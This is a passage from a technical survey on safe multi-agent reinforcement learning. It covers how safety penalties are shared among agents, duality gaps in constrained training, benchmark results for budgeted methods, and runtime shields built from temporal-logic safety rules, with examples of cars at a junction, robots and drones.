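A shared penalty lowers every agent's reward by the same amount, whoever caused the violation. If two of three cars collide while the third waits at the line, the third also loses K and lowers its estimate of the value of waiting. With enough data this error averages out, because the third car would have lost K whatever it did. But violations become rare as training progresses, so there is little data to correct the error, and until it is corrected the penalty can discourage careful behavior. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest that safety may need its own form of credit assignment, a way to estimate how much each agent contributed to a violation.

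*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) studied the problem with three simulated robots that push a shared package past obstacles. To get around an obstacle, one robot may have to push sideways while the other two keep pushing towards the goal. If all three receive equal shares of the penalty for a near miss, their corrections can conflict and leave the package stuck. *SafeDiSTL* instead used the simulator's equations to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the safety margin of the whole run, then divided the penalty in proportion without changing its total.

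With one obstacle, the package avoided all contact in 82.0 per cent of test runs, against 33.4 per cent for a standard method with a shared, automatically adjusted penalty. It reached the goal without contact in 35.6 per cent of runs, against 7.0 per cent for the standard method. The two methods measured violations differently, so the division of blame may not explain all of the improvement. The improvement did not last as the task became harder. With three obstacles, the package avoided contact slightly less often than the standard method, and only 3.5 per cent of its runs were both safe and successful, against 2.2 per cent for the standard method.

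A car in danger on the road often did not cause the danger. A car that merges too late may force the car behind it to brake, yet a penalty based on time to collision rises for both. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, define an agent's responsibility as avoidable risk, which is the predicted risk of its actual action minus the risk under a safer policy. They tested this in a simulator where automated cars join a main road among simulated human drivers. In dense traffic, they replaced the individual shares of responsibility with equal ones and left the rest of the method unchanged. Average speed fell from 21.97 to 13.90 metres per second, and the proportion of runs in which every car on the ramp merged without a crash fell from 31 to 13 per cent. Although the traffic was slower, the crash rate was higher, at 6.67 per cent with equal shares compared with 4.67 per cent with individual ones.

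It is hard to tell which car influenced which, because cars may brake together for a common reason, such as congestion ahead. Teng and colleagues built a test in which car A influenced car B and car B influenced car C, while a hidden preference affected all three. When the direct influences were weakest, their method still found both real links more than 90 per cent of the time, but 68 per cent of the time it also reported a direct link from A to C, which did not exist. An algorithm that uses such links to decide which car to correct will sometimes choose the wrong one.

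### Freezing

Agents can also satisfy a safety constraint by giving up on the task. In the team version of the junction game with K = 98, both cars wait in 98 per cent of their meetings. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, only one of which carries an urgent package. Either robot could give way, but both wait if the penalty weighs equally on them, because the constraint rules out a collision without determining who should go first.

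Teng and colleagues found a similar result in experiments on merging in dense traffic. They trained cars with MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent algorithm, on a reward that penalised both collisions and late merging. Cars crashed in 11 per cent of runs, and every car merged successfully in 12.33 per cent. In the remaining runs, roughly 77 per cent, no car crashed but at least one never got off the ramp. Traffic as a whole kept moving, so "freezing" here means that some cars failed to merge, not that all traffic stopped. The researchers' own method reduced the problem but still left about 64 per cent of runs unfinished.

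Some of this caution has no safety benefit. Zheng and colleagues simulated a city in which six outer regions send vehicles through a shared centre that must not become overloaded. Two standard constrained methods reduced overloading about as much as their own method, which divided the blame for it. But the standard methods completed only 47.6 and 42.5 per cent as many trips as an algorithm with no constraint, while theirs completed 71.4 per cent.

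A frozen system does meet a hard constraint against collisions. The danger comes when the designer lowers the penalty, the obvious way to get traffic moving, because at the junction this also brings back the collisions.

### Penalties that become outdated

At the junction, a fixed penalty deters car A less as car B learns to yield, and eventually A does better by going. If B has likewise learned that A yields, both start going again, and collisions return until the cars become cautious. This cycle can repeat indefinitely if both cars switch to their best response at the same time.

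The designer could raise the penalty K to compensate, but to deter a car from going, K must stay above (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability that the other car goes. This bound grows without limit as q approaches zero. If the penalty always kept both cars waiting, neither would get through the junction.

Adalat and colleagues note that the other agents' learning also changes which actions are safe. Cao and colleagues observe that when one learner updates its policy, the set of policies that satisfy a shared constraint changes for the others.

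Few studies directly measure how many violations this causes, but the drone experiments offer indirect evidence. Drones that trained against earlier versions of themselves completed about 90 per cent of a four-drone race against their own copies, compared with about 60 per cent for those that trained only with three partners learning alongside them. Training against old versions keeps a learner from forgetting how to handle behaviour that its current opponents have abandoned, but it also adds variety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of outdated experience.

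### Exploitation by an adversary

Other cars can exploit a car's collision penalty to make it yield. If car B goes on more than a fraction 1/(1 + K) of approaches, a car A that maximises only its own reward does best to yield every time. With K = 98, B only has to go on slightly more than 1 per cent of approaches. Raising A's penalty lowers this threshold, which makes A easier to exploit.

An attacker that wants a crash and does not care about its own losses can go every time. If A still goes with its equilibrium probability of 1/99, the collision rate rises from one in 9,801 meetings to one in 99. A can learn to yield, but only after enough experience with the attacker, which then controls the junction.

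The drone races are a partial parallel. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races between policies from different training methods. The drones that had trained alone, and so never gave way, won the most races but also crashed the most. The researchers note that such a policy may be the better choice if only winning counts. These drones were also slightly faster, averaging 4.93 seconds per lap against 4.96 for the league-trained drones, so it is unclear how many of their wins came from opponents yielding. They had not been trained to exploit cautious opponents, and a policy that had been might do even better.

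### What a better reward can repair

A reward shapes agents' behavior through training, so it can help when the agents already have the information they need to act safely. Misplaced blame is the clearest case, because dividing a penalty more accurately changes the training signal.

A reward can also penalize dangerous actions earlier. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, trained simulated cars at a four-way intersection with a penalty based on a control barrier function, a formula that can test whether two cars' joint action lets the gap between them close too quickly. The penalty is zero if the action passes the test, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation up to a fixed maximum. Cars trained this way outperformed cars trained with penalties based on distance or time to collision, and their results depended less on tuning. The main score added a point for each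 completed crossing and subtracted one for each collision, so cars could score well and still collide. It also deducted points for uncomfortable driving.

Freezing is partly repairable too, if one designer trains all the agents. Cao and colleagues give agent i the training reward

rᵢ − Nλρᵢc,

where rᵢ is its task reward, c is the shared safety cost, λ is the overall penalty weight, N is the number of agents and ρᵢ is the agent's share of the penalty. The shares add up to 1, and equal shares give the ordinary penalty. Their algorithm adjusts the shares to raise the agents' total task reward. Across four tasks with between 3 and 400 agents, it achieved the highest average total, up to 29 per cent above methods with equal shares or separate penalty weights. Its safety limits applied to average costs, so the result concerns who should give way and not whether a hard constraint holds.

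At the junction, a right-of-way rule in the reward would eliminate the equilibrium with collisions that unequal collision penalties alone would leave. Suppose north–south traffic has priority, and an east–west car loses 2 whenever it goes while a north–south car is waiting. Going is then worth at most −1 to the east–west car, so it yields and the north–south car goes. This is the only equilibrium, and it is safe. The rule works because each car can tell which road it is on and both cars trained under the same rule.

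Without those conditions, no reward is enough. Identical cars with identical observations need a signal or some other way to break the tie. Unfamiliar partners need a shared convention, or enough time and information to work one out. An adversary has its own goals, which the designer's reward does not change. Even if the two manufacturers in the earlier example each multiplied their penalties by a thousand, a north–south car from the first would still collide with an east–west car from the second. A traffic light that both cars obeyed would prevent the crash.

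## Do constrained training methods close the gap?

The designer chose the weights of the penalties discussed so far. Constrained reinforcement learning removes the need to guess these weights. The designer sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight that keeps the agents within it. This approach has a strong mathematical justification for a single agent, but with several agents that act independently, it can fail even in a game with two agents and two actions, because sometimes no penalty weight leads to the best policy within the limit.

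### A cost with its own budget

In a constrained Markov decision process, a single agent must choose a policy π that maximises V_r(π), the expected total of the reward r. It must also keep V_c(π), the expected total of the cost c, within a budget d, so that V_c(π) ≤ d.

The usual method combines the two totals in a single formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ(d − V_c(π)).

For a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, maximising L amounts to training on the penalised reward r − λc, because λd is the same for every policy. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating the multiplier with a small step size η:

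λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d)).

The penalty weight therefore rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Let P* be the highest reward that any policy can earn within the budget. For every λ, the maximum of L is at least P*, because the second term does not reduce L for a policy within the budget. The lowest of these maxima over all λ is D*, and the duality gap is D* − P*. When the gap is zero and some λ attains D*, the best policy within the budget is also optimal for the penalised reward at that λ. This is not guaranteed when the gap is positive.

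### Why the method suits a single agent

Suppose a single controller has two plans and an average cost budget of 1/2. The first plan earns a reward of 3 at no cost, and the second earns 4 at a cost of 1. The controller does best by choosing between them with a fair coin, which earns 3.5 on average and uses exactly the budget. A penalty weight of 1 lowers the second plan's score to 3, so the plans tie and the coin toss is one of the optimal policies under the penalized reward.

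*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a single agent whenever rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the share of discounted time the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these shares, and any average of two occupation measures also belongs to some policy, so the agent can always achieve a compromise between two policies. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget. A concave curve has a straight line resting on top of it at every interior point, and the slope of that line is the multiplier. The result nearly holds for neural networks too, because a network that can match any policy to within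 ε can match its occupation measure to within ε/(1 − γ).

Even with a zero gap, training can end with a policy that exceeds the budget. At a weight of 1, the controller's second plan scores as well as the coin toss, and an algorithm that settles on that plan will spend twice the budget. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must divide its time between two areas. The correct multipliers make both areas equally valuable, so a robot that never leaves the first area scores as well as one that visits both.

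For this reason, guarantees often apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, as in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025). Deploying the mixture means picking one of these policies at random. The mixture can meet the budget on average over many draws, but a particular policy can exceed it for as long as it runs. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead aims to make the final policy converge. Its method adds a small term of strength μ to the problem. At the solution of this altered problem, the policy violates each active constraint by μ times that constraint's multiplier, so a smaller μ brings the policy closer to the limit.

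The single-agent result also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must prepare for the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### A counterexample with two agents

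Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, showed that the zero-gap result does not carry over to several agents. Their counterexample is a cooperative game with one state, in which two agents each play 1 or 2 and share the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
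| **Agent 1 plays 2** | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

The budget is again 1/2, so the agents may both play 2 at most half the time. Let x and y be the probabilities with which they independently play 2. The expected cost is xy, and the expected reward is

3 − x − y + 3xy.

For a given cost xy, the reward is highest when x + y is smallest, which happens when x = y. Using the whole budget gives x = y = √(1/2), or about 0.71, and a reward of 4.5 − √2, or about 3.09. This is the highest reward that any pair of independent policies can earn within the budget.

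Replacing the budget with a penalty of fixed weight λ cannot make the policies that earn 3.09 optimal. With the penalty, the agents score 4 − λ if both play 2, 3 if both play 1, and 2 if their actions differ. If λ is below 1, the best choice is for both always to play 2, which incurs twice the cost the budget allows. If λ is above 1, the best choice is for both always to play 1, which is safe but earns only 3. If λ is exactly 1, these two choices tie at 3, while the policies that earn 3.09 before the penalty score only 2.59 because the agents' actions differ 41 per cent of the time.

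An adjustable multiplier doesn't help. When λ is just below 1, both agents learn to play 2, the cost exceeds the budget, and the algorithm raises λ. Once λ passes 1, both switch to playing 1, the cost drops to zero, and λ falls again. If each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ, the agents keep switching between a policy that exceeds the budget and one that earns 3.

The lowest maximum of the Lagrangian is D* = 3.5, so the duality gap is about 0.41. The agents can reach 3.5 only with a shared signal. If both see the same coin toss and play 1 on heads and 2 on tails, they earn 3.5 and exactly meet the budget. This puts them in the same position as the single controller, whose two plans had the same rewards and costs. If each agent tosses its own coin instead, their actions differ half the time and they earn 2.75.

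The problem also depends on the size of the budget:

| Budget | Best reward with independent choices | Best reward with a shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.09 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.52 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

By weighting the coin suitably, the team can reach any point on the straight line from 3 to 4. Independent agents match this line only at its two ends and fall below it in between. A penalty can lead them to either end, but not to the points on their curve between the ends.

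### What the lack of a shared signal costs

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traced the gap to the product-policy condition, under which each agent draws its action independently. In terms of occupation measures, this condition is a set of quadratic equations. For two agents with two actions and a single state, it reduces to

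p₁₁ · p₂₂ = p₁₂ · p₂₁,

where p₁₂, for example, is the probability that the first agent plays 1 and the second plays 2. The policies "both always play 1" and "both always play 2" each satisfy the equation, but a half-and-half mixture of them gives 1/4 on the left and 0 on the right. Since averages of permitted policies may not be permitted themselves, the set is no longer convex and the single-agent proof breaks down.

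The difficulty comes from combining constraints with agents that act independently. A constrained problem with one agent is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. A cooperative problem without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, which agents can carry out without a shared signal. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the combined problem.

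They also showed that in cooperative games, the duality gap is exactly the reward that independent agents forgo because they cannot coordinate their random choices. At any fixed penalty weight, a shared signal gives a team no advantage, because one of its best policies is deterministic. The dual value D* is therefore the same with and without the signal, but a team with the signal is effectively a single agent and can attain D*. The gap is positive only if every optimal policy of the team with the signal requires coordinated random choices.

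In one of their examples, the gap is 3/4. They then re-analysed the standard primal-dual algorithm for a general gap Δ. Their upper bound on the constraint violation, weighted by the largest multipliers allowed, has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds of training and another, equal to 2Δ, that more training does not reduce. An upper bound alone doesn't prove that violations will occur, but they also constructed a problem in which the primal-dual algorithm always produces a policy that breaks the constraint. A primal algorithm, which works on the constrained problem directly without a multiplier, reaches the optimum there. In another of their examples, the results are reversed, so removing the multipliers does not always help.

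The gap may also matter less in practice than in these small games. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on cooperative teams had good experimental results with Lagrangian methods, though without theoretical guarantees.

### Ways to restore duality

The most direct remedy is to let the agents share a signal. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, studied correlated equilibria, in which a shared device draws a joint action and sends each agent its part. At equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its part in a way that still satisfies the constraints. They proved that the duality gap for this problem is zero and gave a primal-dual algorithm whose error and constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. But the agents still need the shared device after training, and the most common training scheme removes the central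 unit before deployment.

Two other papers claim that the gap is zero for agents that randomise independently, which is hard to reconcile with the counterexample. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, consider teams that see only part of the state and aim for a low total discounted cost over unlimited steps. The two-by-two game, repeated with a discount factor of 0.1, appears to meet their assumptions. The first step then carries 90 per cent of the weight, and independent agents can earn a weighted average of at most about 3.16 per step, while the dual value is still 3.5. The conflict probably comes from a step in the proof that requires mixtures of independent team policies to be independent too.

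Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, use a stronger form of Slater's condition, which requires that each agent be able to bring the shared cost below the limit by itself, whatever the other agents do. They provide an algorithm to test for this condition, but it does not rule out a gap. The two-by-two game satisfies it, since either agent can reduce the cost to zero by always playing 1, and the game still has a gap. Their formal dual problem considers only policies already within the budget, so a multiplier of zero closes the gap trivially, but the penalised training in their algorithm does not have this restriction.

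Agorio and colleagues use the cycling that other methods try to prevent. They train the agents to act well for every value of the multipliers, which keep changing after deployment. In a patrol task, the multiplier for a neglected region rises until a robot goes there, then falls. The robots estimate the multipliers from one-bit messages passed between neighbours, so the multipliers act as a shared signal for when to switch tasks. The researchers proved that each region's long-run share of time meets its target to within a small margin, and a simulated team of five robots met the targets for six regions in every run. With a cycling multiplier, the agents in the two-by-two game would likewise earn an average of 3.5 within the budget. They would still play the costly action pair in half the rounds, which is acceptable for patrol schedules but not for collisions.

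### Updating one agent at a time

Alatur and colleagues avoid multipliers in their own algorithm, coordinate ascent. The agents start with a joint policy that satisfies the constraints. Each agent then finds the best improvement it can make without violating the constraints, assuming the others keep their policies fixed. Only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy, and the process repeats until no agent can gain more than a set tolerance. Because only one agent changes its policy at a time, changes that are safe on their own cannot combine to violate the constraints.

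The result is approximately a generalised Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy unless it breaks the shared constraint. Such an equilibrium can earn less reward than the best joint policy. If both agents in the two-by-two game start by always playing 1, the algorithm stops immediately with a reward of 3, because the reward would fall if only one agent switched to 2.

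*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) updates agents one at a time under constraints that must hold in every state, not just on average. Each agent learns a task policy and a safety policy that is as cautious as possible. Together, the safety policies define a region in which the team can stay safe indefinitely by following them. The task policies may choose only actions that keep the team in this region. Updating the agents in turn also reduces computation. With ten agents and five actions each, the algorithm compares 50 options in each state instead of nearly ten million.

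Their convergence proof assumes deterministic dynamics and covers finite sets of states and actions, with an extension to compact spaces. For robots with continuous actions, they built a neural-network version that only approximates the procedure. It can't compute the sets of safe actions exactly, so it uses Lagrange multipliers after all.

### How well trained teams keep to a budget

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) tests budgets in a simulation where agents must reach their goals without colliding. Its method, SS-MARL, allows each agent an average of one collision per run. It limits how far each update can change a policy, and if the policy exceeds the budget, a recovery step reduces collisions without regard to reward. The agents also exchange information through a graph neural network, which can handle varying numbers of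 neighbours.

They compared SS-MARL with InforMARL, which also uses a graph network but relies on a collision penalty. The other two methods had no graph network: RMACPO used the same budget as SS-MARL, and RMAPPO used a penalty. The table gives average collision costs, which appear to be totals for the team, with the share of runs in which every agent reached its goal in brackets:

| | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
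|---|---|---|---|
| Team budget | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| SS-MARL (budget) | 2.06 (100%) | 4.11 (93%) | 7.00 (3%) |
| InforMARL (penalty) | 3.93 (98%) | 11.65 (52%) | 14.03 (0%) |
| RMACPO (budget) | 7.72 (87%) | 23.52 (0%) | 38.20 (0%) |
| RMAPPO (penalty) | 10.42 (96%) | 13.87 (6%) | 38.06 (0%) |

SS-MARL was the only method to stay within budget at every team size. Du and colleagues also tried larger penalties for the penalty-based methods, but these stopped the rewards from converging and did not improve safety. RMACPO also trained with a budget, but it exceeded that budget at every size, and with six agents it had about twice as many collisions as InforMARL. The graph network may therefore explain much of SS-MARL's advantage over the methods without one.

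Agents could also satisfy the cost constraint and still do a lot of harm. Nine agents with an average cost of 7.00 satisfied it, yet they collided repeatedly and almost never completed the task. Policies trained with three agents did better in a separate test with up to 96 agents, which allowed more space and time. More than 90 per cent of runs succeeded, with fewer than five collisions per agent.

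### Training for zero violations

To prevent collisions altogether, a designer could set the budget to zero. Zhang and colleagues explain that Lagrangian methods then become unstable because costs are never negative, so the multiplier can rise after a violation but can never fall. As it grows, it causes larger policy updates, and training can collapse. The official code for one popular Lagrangian method sets the multiplier's learning rate to only 10⁻⁷, which keeps the multiplier close to its starting value, so in practice the designer is again choosing a fixed penalty.

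Their alternative, Def-MARL, sets a target z for the total task cost, such as time or distance. The policy takes z as an input, and training minimises the larger of two numbers: the worst safety violation over the run, and the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. When z is large, the safety violation is the larger number, so training reduces it. Once the policy is safe, training reduces the task cost. After deployment, each agent looks for the smallest z that is still safe according to its learned safety estimate. A large z does not inflate the training updates, because the method adds and subtracts z instead of multiplying by it.

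Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and Lagrangian methods on eight simulated tasks. Def-MARL was about as safe as the most conservative alternatives and performed about as well as the least safe ones, using the same settings for every task. In a corridor task with three goals, the team left one agent behind when penalties were small and ignored the goals when they were large.

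Def-MARL was also tested on small drones flying through a real corridor. The drones learned to pass through one at a time and succeeded in all 16 runs. Model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead, succeeded in 62.5 per cent of runs when each drone planned for itself and in none when a central planner controlled all the drones. With only 16 runs, Def-MARL's true failure rate could still be as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

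Def-MARL aims for zero violations but does not guarantee this, because it relies on a neural network's estimate of which behaviour is safe. In one task with three agents, 93.4 per cent of agents stayed safe when the method used this estimate without a safety margin. With the largest margin, all of them stayed safe but performed the task somewhat worse. In another test, policies trained with eight agents controlled 512, and 99.5 per cent stayed safe, which still leaves two or three unsafe agents in an average run.

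### How far the duality results reach

The duality gap is a much stronger argument against using penalties for average budgets than against using them for hard constraints. In the two-by-two game, any penalty weight above 1 keeps the agents safe. If the budget is 1/2, these agents earn 0.09 less than the best independent policies and 0.5 less than a team that shares a coin. If the budget is zero, their reward of 3 is the most that any team can earn.

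The same reasoning works for any cooperative game with finitely many states and actions in which every agent sees the full state and some joint policy never incurs a cost. There are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so there is a smallest positive expected cost among those that can incur one. A penalty weight larger than the range of possible rewards divided by that smallest cost makes all of those policies worse than the safe policy. Since an unconstrained team always has an optimal deterministic policy, the agents don't need a shared signal to carry it out. A large enough finite penalty therefore makes every optimal team policy safe, much as Massiani and colleagues proved for a single agent in a deterministic system.

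As with a single agent, the weight may have to be very large if accidents are rare, and training may not find an optimal policy. The result also assumes that the agents share one reward and that they can learn different roles, which identical cars at the junction cannot do.

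## How does a shield block unsafe joint actions?

A shield acts directly on the actions that agents propose, whereas penalties and cost budgets change what agents learn. Engineers compute the shield before training from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment, then place it between the agents and the environment. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted it to a single learning agent.

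### The safety rule

Engineers write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". The rule for the junction is

G ¬(A inside ∧ B inside),

which means that the two cars are never inside the junction at the same step. Rules can also cover timing. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the valve that fills a water tank, and every setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. Part of the rule is

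G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)),

so a valve that closes must stay closed for two more one-second steps.

Shields enforce rules from the safety fragment of this logic. A rule belongs to the fragment if every run that breaks it does so after finitely many steps, in a way that nothing later can undo. "The cars never collide" is such a rule. "Every waiting car eventually crosses" is not a safety rule but what logicians call a liveness property, because a car could still cross later no matter how long it has waited. Adding a deadline, as in "Every waiting car crosses within 60 steps", makes it a safety rule, since a car still waiting at step 61 has broken it.

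Adalat and colleagues define the fragment by its grammar. Formulas may combine basic facts with "and", "or", "next" and "weak until", and may negate only the basic facts. "P weak until Q" means P holds until Q happens, or forever if Q never does. The junction rule fits this grammar when written as G(¬A inside ∨ ¬B inside).

A shield built from the junction rule does not prevent freezing, because two cars that yield forever satisfy the rule. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields can still support some liveness goals by blocking actions that would put them out of reach. For example, a shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination.

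### From the rule to a game

Software translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state based on what happens at each step. The automaton enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. The junction rule needs only one ordinary state and one error state. The valve rule needs more states because the automaton must track how recently the valve changed.

The environment model is also an automaton, which specifies what can happen after each joint action. It can be much less detailed than a full simulator. Könighofer and colleagues note that the model for a delivery drone can leave out the temperature and the drone's destination, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building.

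The software then combines the two automata into a two-player game. One player chooses the joint actions, and the other chooses the environment's responses from those the model allows. The first player wins if the run never reaches the error state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, the first player's strategy must work against every allowed response, however unlikely.

To solve the game, an algorithm works backward from the unsafe states. It marks a state as dangerous if, for every joint action, the environment has a response that leads to an unsafe state or one already marked dangerous. It repeats this step until it finds no more dangerous states. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the system can stay safe forever.

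Suppose two cars are waiting at a junction. A car that goes spends one step committed, when it is too late to brake, then one step inside the junction, and then leaves. The only unsafe state has both cars inside. The algorithm first marks the state in which both cars are committed, because both will be inside at the next step whatever they do. From the waiting state, (go, go) leads to this marked state, but the other three joint actions don't, so the waiting state belongs to the winning region. The algorithm finds no more dangerous states and stops. The resulting shield blocks (go, go) two steps before the cars would collide.

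A more cautious model gives a stricter shield. If a car may need two steps to clear the junction, the state where A has just entered and B is committed is also dangerous. The shield must then stop B from going while A is committed, so B waits one step longer.

The water tank requires the same kind of planning. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the tank must stay below 100 litres. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so the shield prevents it from opening when the level is above 93 litres. The combined game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

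Könighofer and colleagues note that the time needed to solve a game is proportional to the size of its graph. The graph, however, grows exponentially with the number of agents. A shortage of software has also been an obstacle. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced TempestPy, a tool for computing and applying shields in Python, and described such end-to-end tools as still scarce.

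### Why the guarantee holds for any policy

At run time, the shield tracks the current state of the game and allows an action only if every response in the model keeps the game in the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so a system that starts in the region never has to leave it, by the same induction that underlies Krasowski and colleagues' safety check. The region contains no unsafe states.

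This proof does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds whatever the agents have learned. Even an agent that tries to cause a crash cannot do so, provided that the shield controls its actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield blocks no more than it has to. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, where the action creates a risk of violation that no later behaviour can remove. Engineers who want a less restrictive shield therefore need a more precise model or a weaker rule. The method for building the shield counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system, so the shield offers no protection against such behaviour.

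### Masking and replacement

Engineers can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. In masking, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In replacement, or post-posed shielding, the agent proposes an action and the shield substitutes a safe one if the proposed action is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe action, or selects a different one if none of them is safe.

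Könighofer and colleagues find that masking is easy to add when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, and hard to add otherwise. Replacement does not require the algorithm to accept such a list, and it works even with a policy that has finished training. With replacement, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Masking also cannot capture the safe joint actions when each car has its own list of allowed actions. At the junction, the safe joint actions are (go, yield), (yield, go) and (yield, yield), and no pair of separate lists produces exactly this set. If "go" is on both lists, the cars can collide. If it is on only one list, the other car can never go first. A mask therefore works for a central controller that picks the whole joint action. When the cars choose separately, a shield that preserves all three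 options has to check both proposed actions together to determine whether to replace one.

### One shield for the whole team

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shielding to MARL with a central shield that checks the joint action of all agents. The shield intervenes only when the joint action is unsafe, and it changes as few agents' actions as possible. It also gives each corrected agent a small penalty, so the agent can learn which actions to avoid.

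Their example has a blue and an orange agent on a row of six cells, and the model tracks only the distance between them. The rule forbids a distance of zero, as well as joint actions in which neighbouring agents would run into each other or swap places. If blue stays and orange, just to its right, tries to move left, the shield makes orange stay too. The shield also prevents agents that are two cells apart from both stepping into the cell between them. The rule does not list this case, but the shield blocks it because the distance would become zero in the game.

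At the junction, a central shield blocks only (go, go). Holding back either car is enough, so the principle of changing as few actions as possible doesn't determine which car should yield. Any rule that breaks this tie is in effect a right-of-way rule. In *Synthesis of minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems*, Bharadwaj et al. (2019) noted this kind of ambiguity and proposed numerical objectives for choosing between corrections.

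The replacement rule also affects how much reward the team can get. In the earlier example, identical cars each go with probability p, and the team earns 1 if exactly one car crosses. If the shield turns (go, go) into (go, yield), one car crosses whenever at least one proposes to go, so the team's expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)². This reaches 1 when both cars always propose to go. If the shield makes both cars wait instead, the expected reward is at most a half. Both shields prevent every collision, which no finite penalty could do for these cars.

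These gains require a component that observes all the agents and can override them after training. Engineers must also solve a game over every combination of the agents' positions and actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute central shields for more than two agents on their test maps.

### Dividing the map among several shields

Their solution was factored shielding, in which each shield monitors one part of the map instead of a fixed group of agents. In the six-cell example, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. An agent that crosses the border has to leave one shield and join the other.

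Suppose blue stays in cell 3 while orange tries to move there from cell 4. The second shield treats orange's move as a request to leave, and the first treats it as a request to join. The first shield blocks the move because the agents would collide. A coordination step then compares the two decisions and keeps orange in cell 4, even if the second shield allowed it to leave.

This creates another danger, because a third agent may be about to enter cell 4, expecting orange to leave. The second shield avoids this by assuming that any request to leave might fail, so it keeps cell 4 closed until orange has left. With this precaution, the factored shields together give the same hard guarantee as a central one.

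Factoring scales better because each game includes only the agents that one shield can monitor at a time. If each agent has five ordinary actions plus "join" and "leave", a shield that monitors up to two agents considers only 49 joint actions, however large the team is. A larger map needs more shields, but each can stay the same size. But agents sometimes have to wait at borders, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had to divide the maps by hand.

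### The 2021 experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested both designs on four grid maps, where two agents had to reach their targets. Agents earned 100 for arriving and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting each other. They learned with CQ-learning, in which agents act independently except where they have detected conflicts. The table shows averages over ten training runs. The collision counts appear to be totals for ten test episodes, and the rewards are per episode.

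| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The agents never collided under either type of shield. The central shield also raised the reward on three of the four maps, most on the MIT map, where agents reached their targets in 28 steps on average instead of 43. Factored shields raised the reward on two maps and lowered it slightly on the others.

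Simple independent Q-learning did much worse without a shield, with 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map, although it had none on the MIT map. Raising the collision penalty for these agents did not reliably eliminate collisions, and it made them take longer routes. On two maps, the agents learned to give up on reaching their targets.

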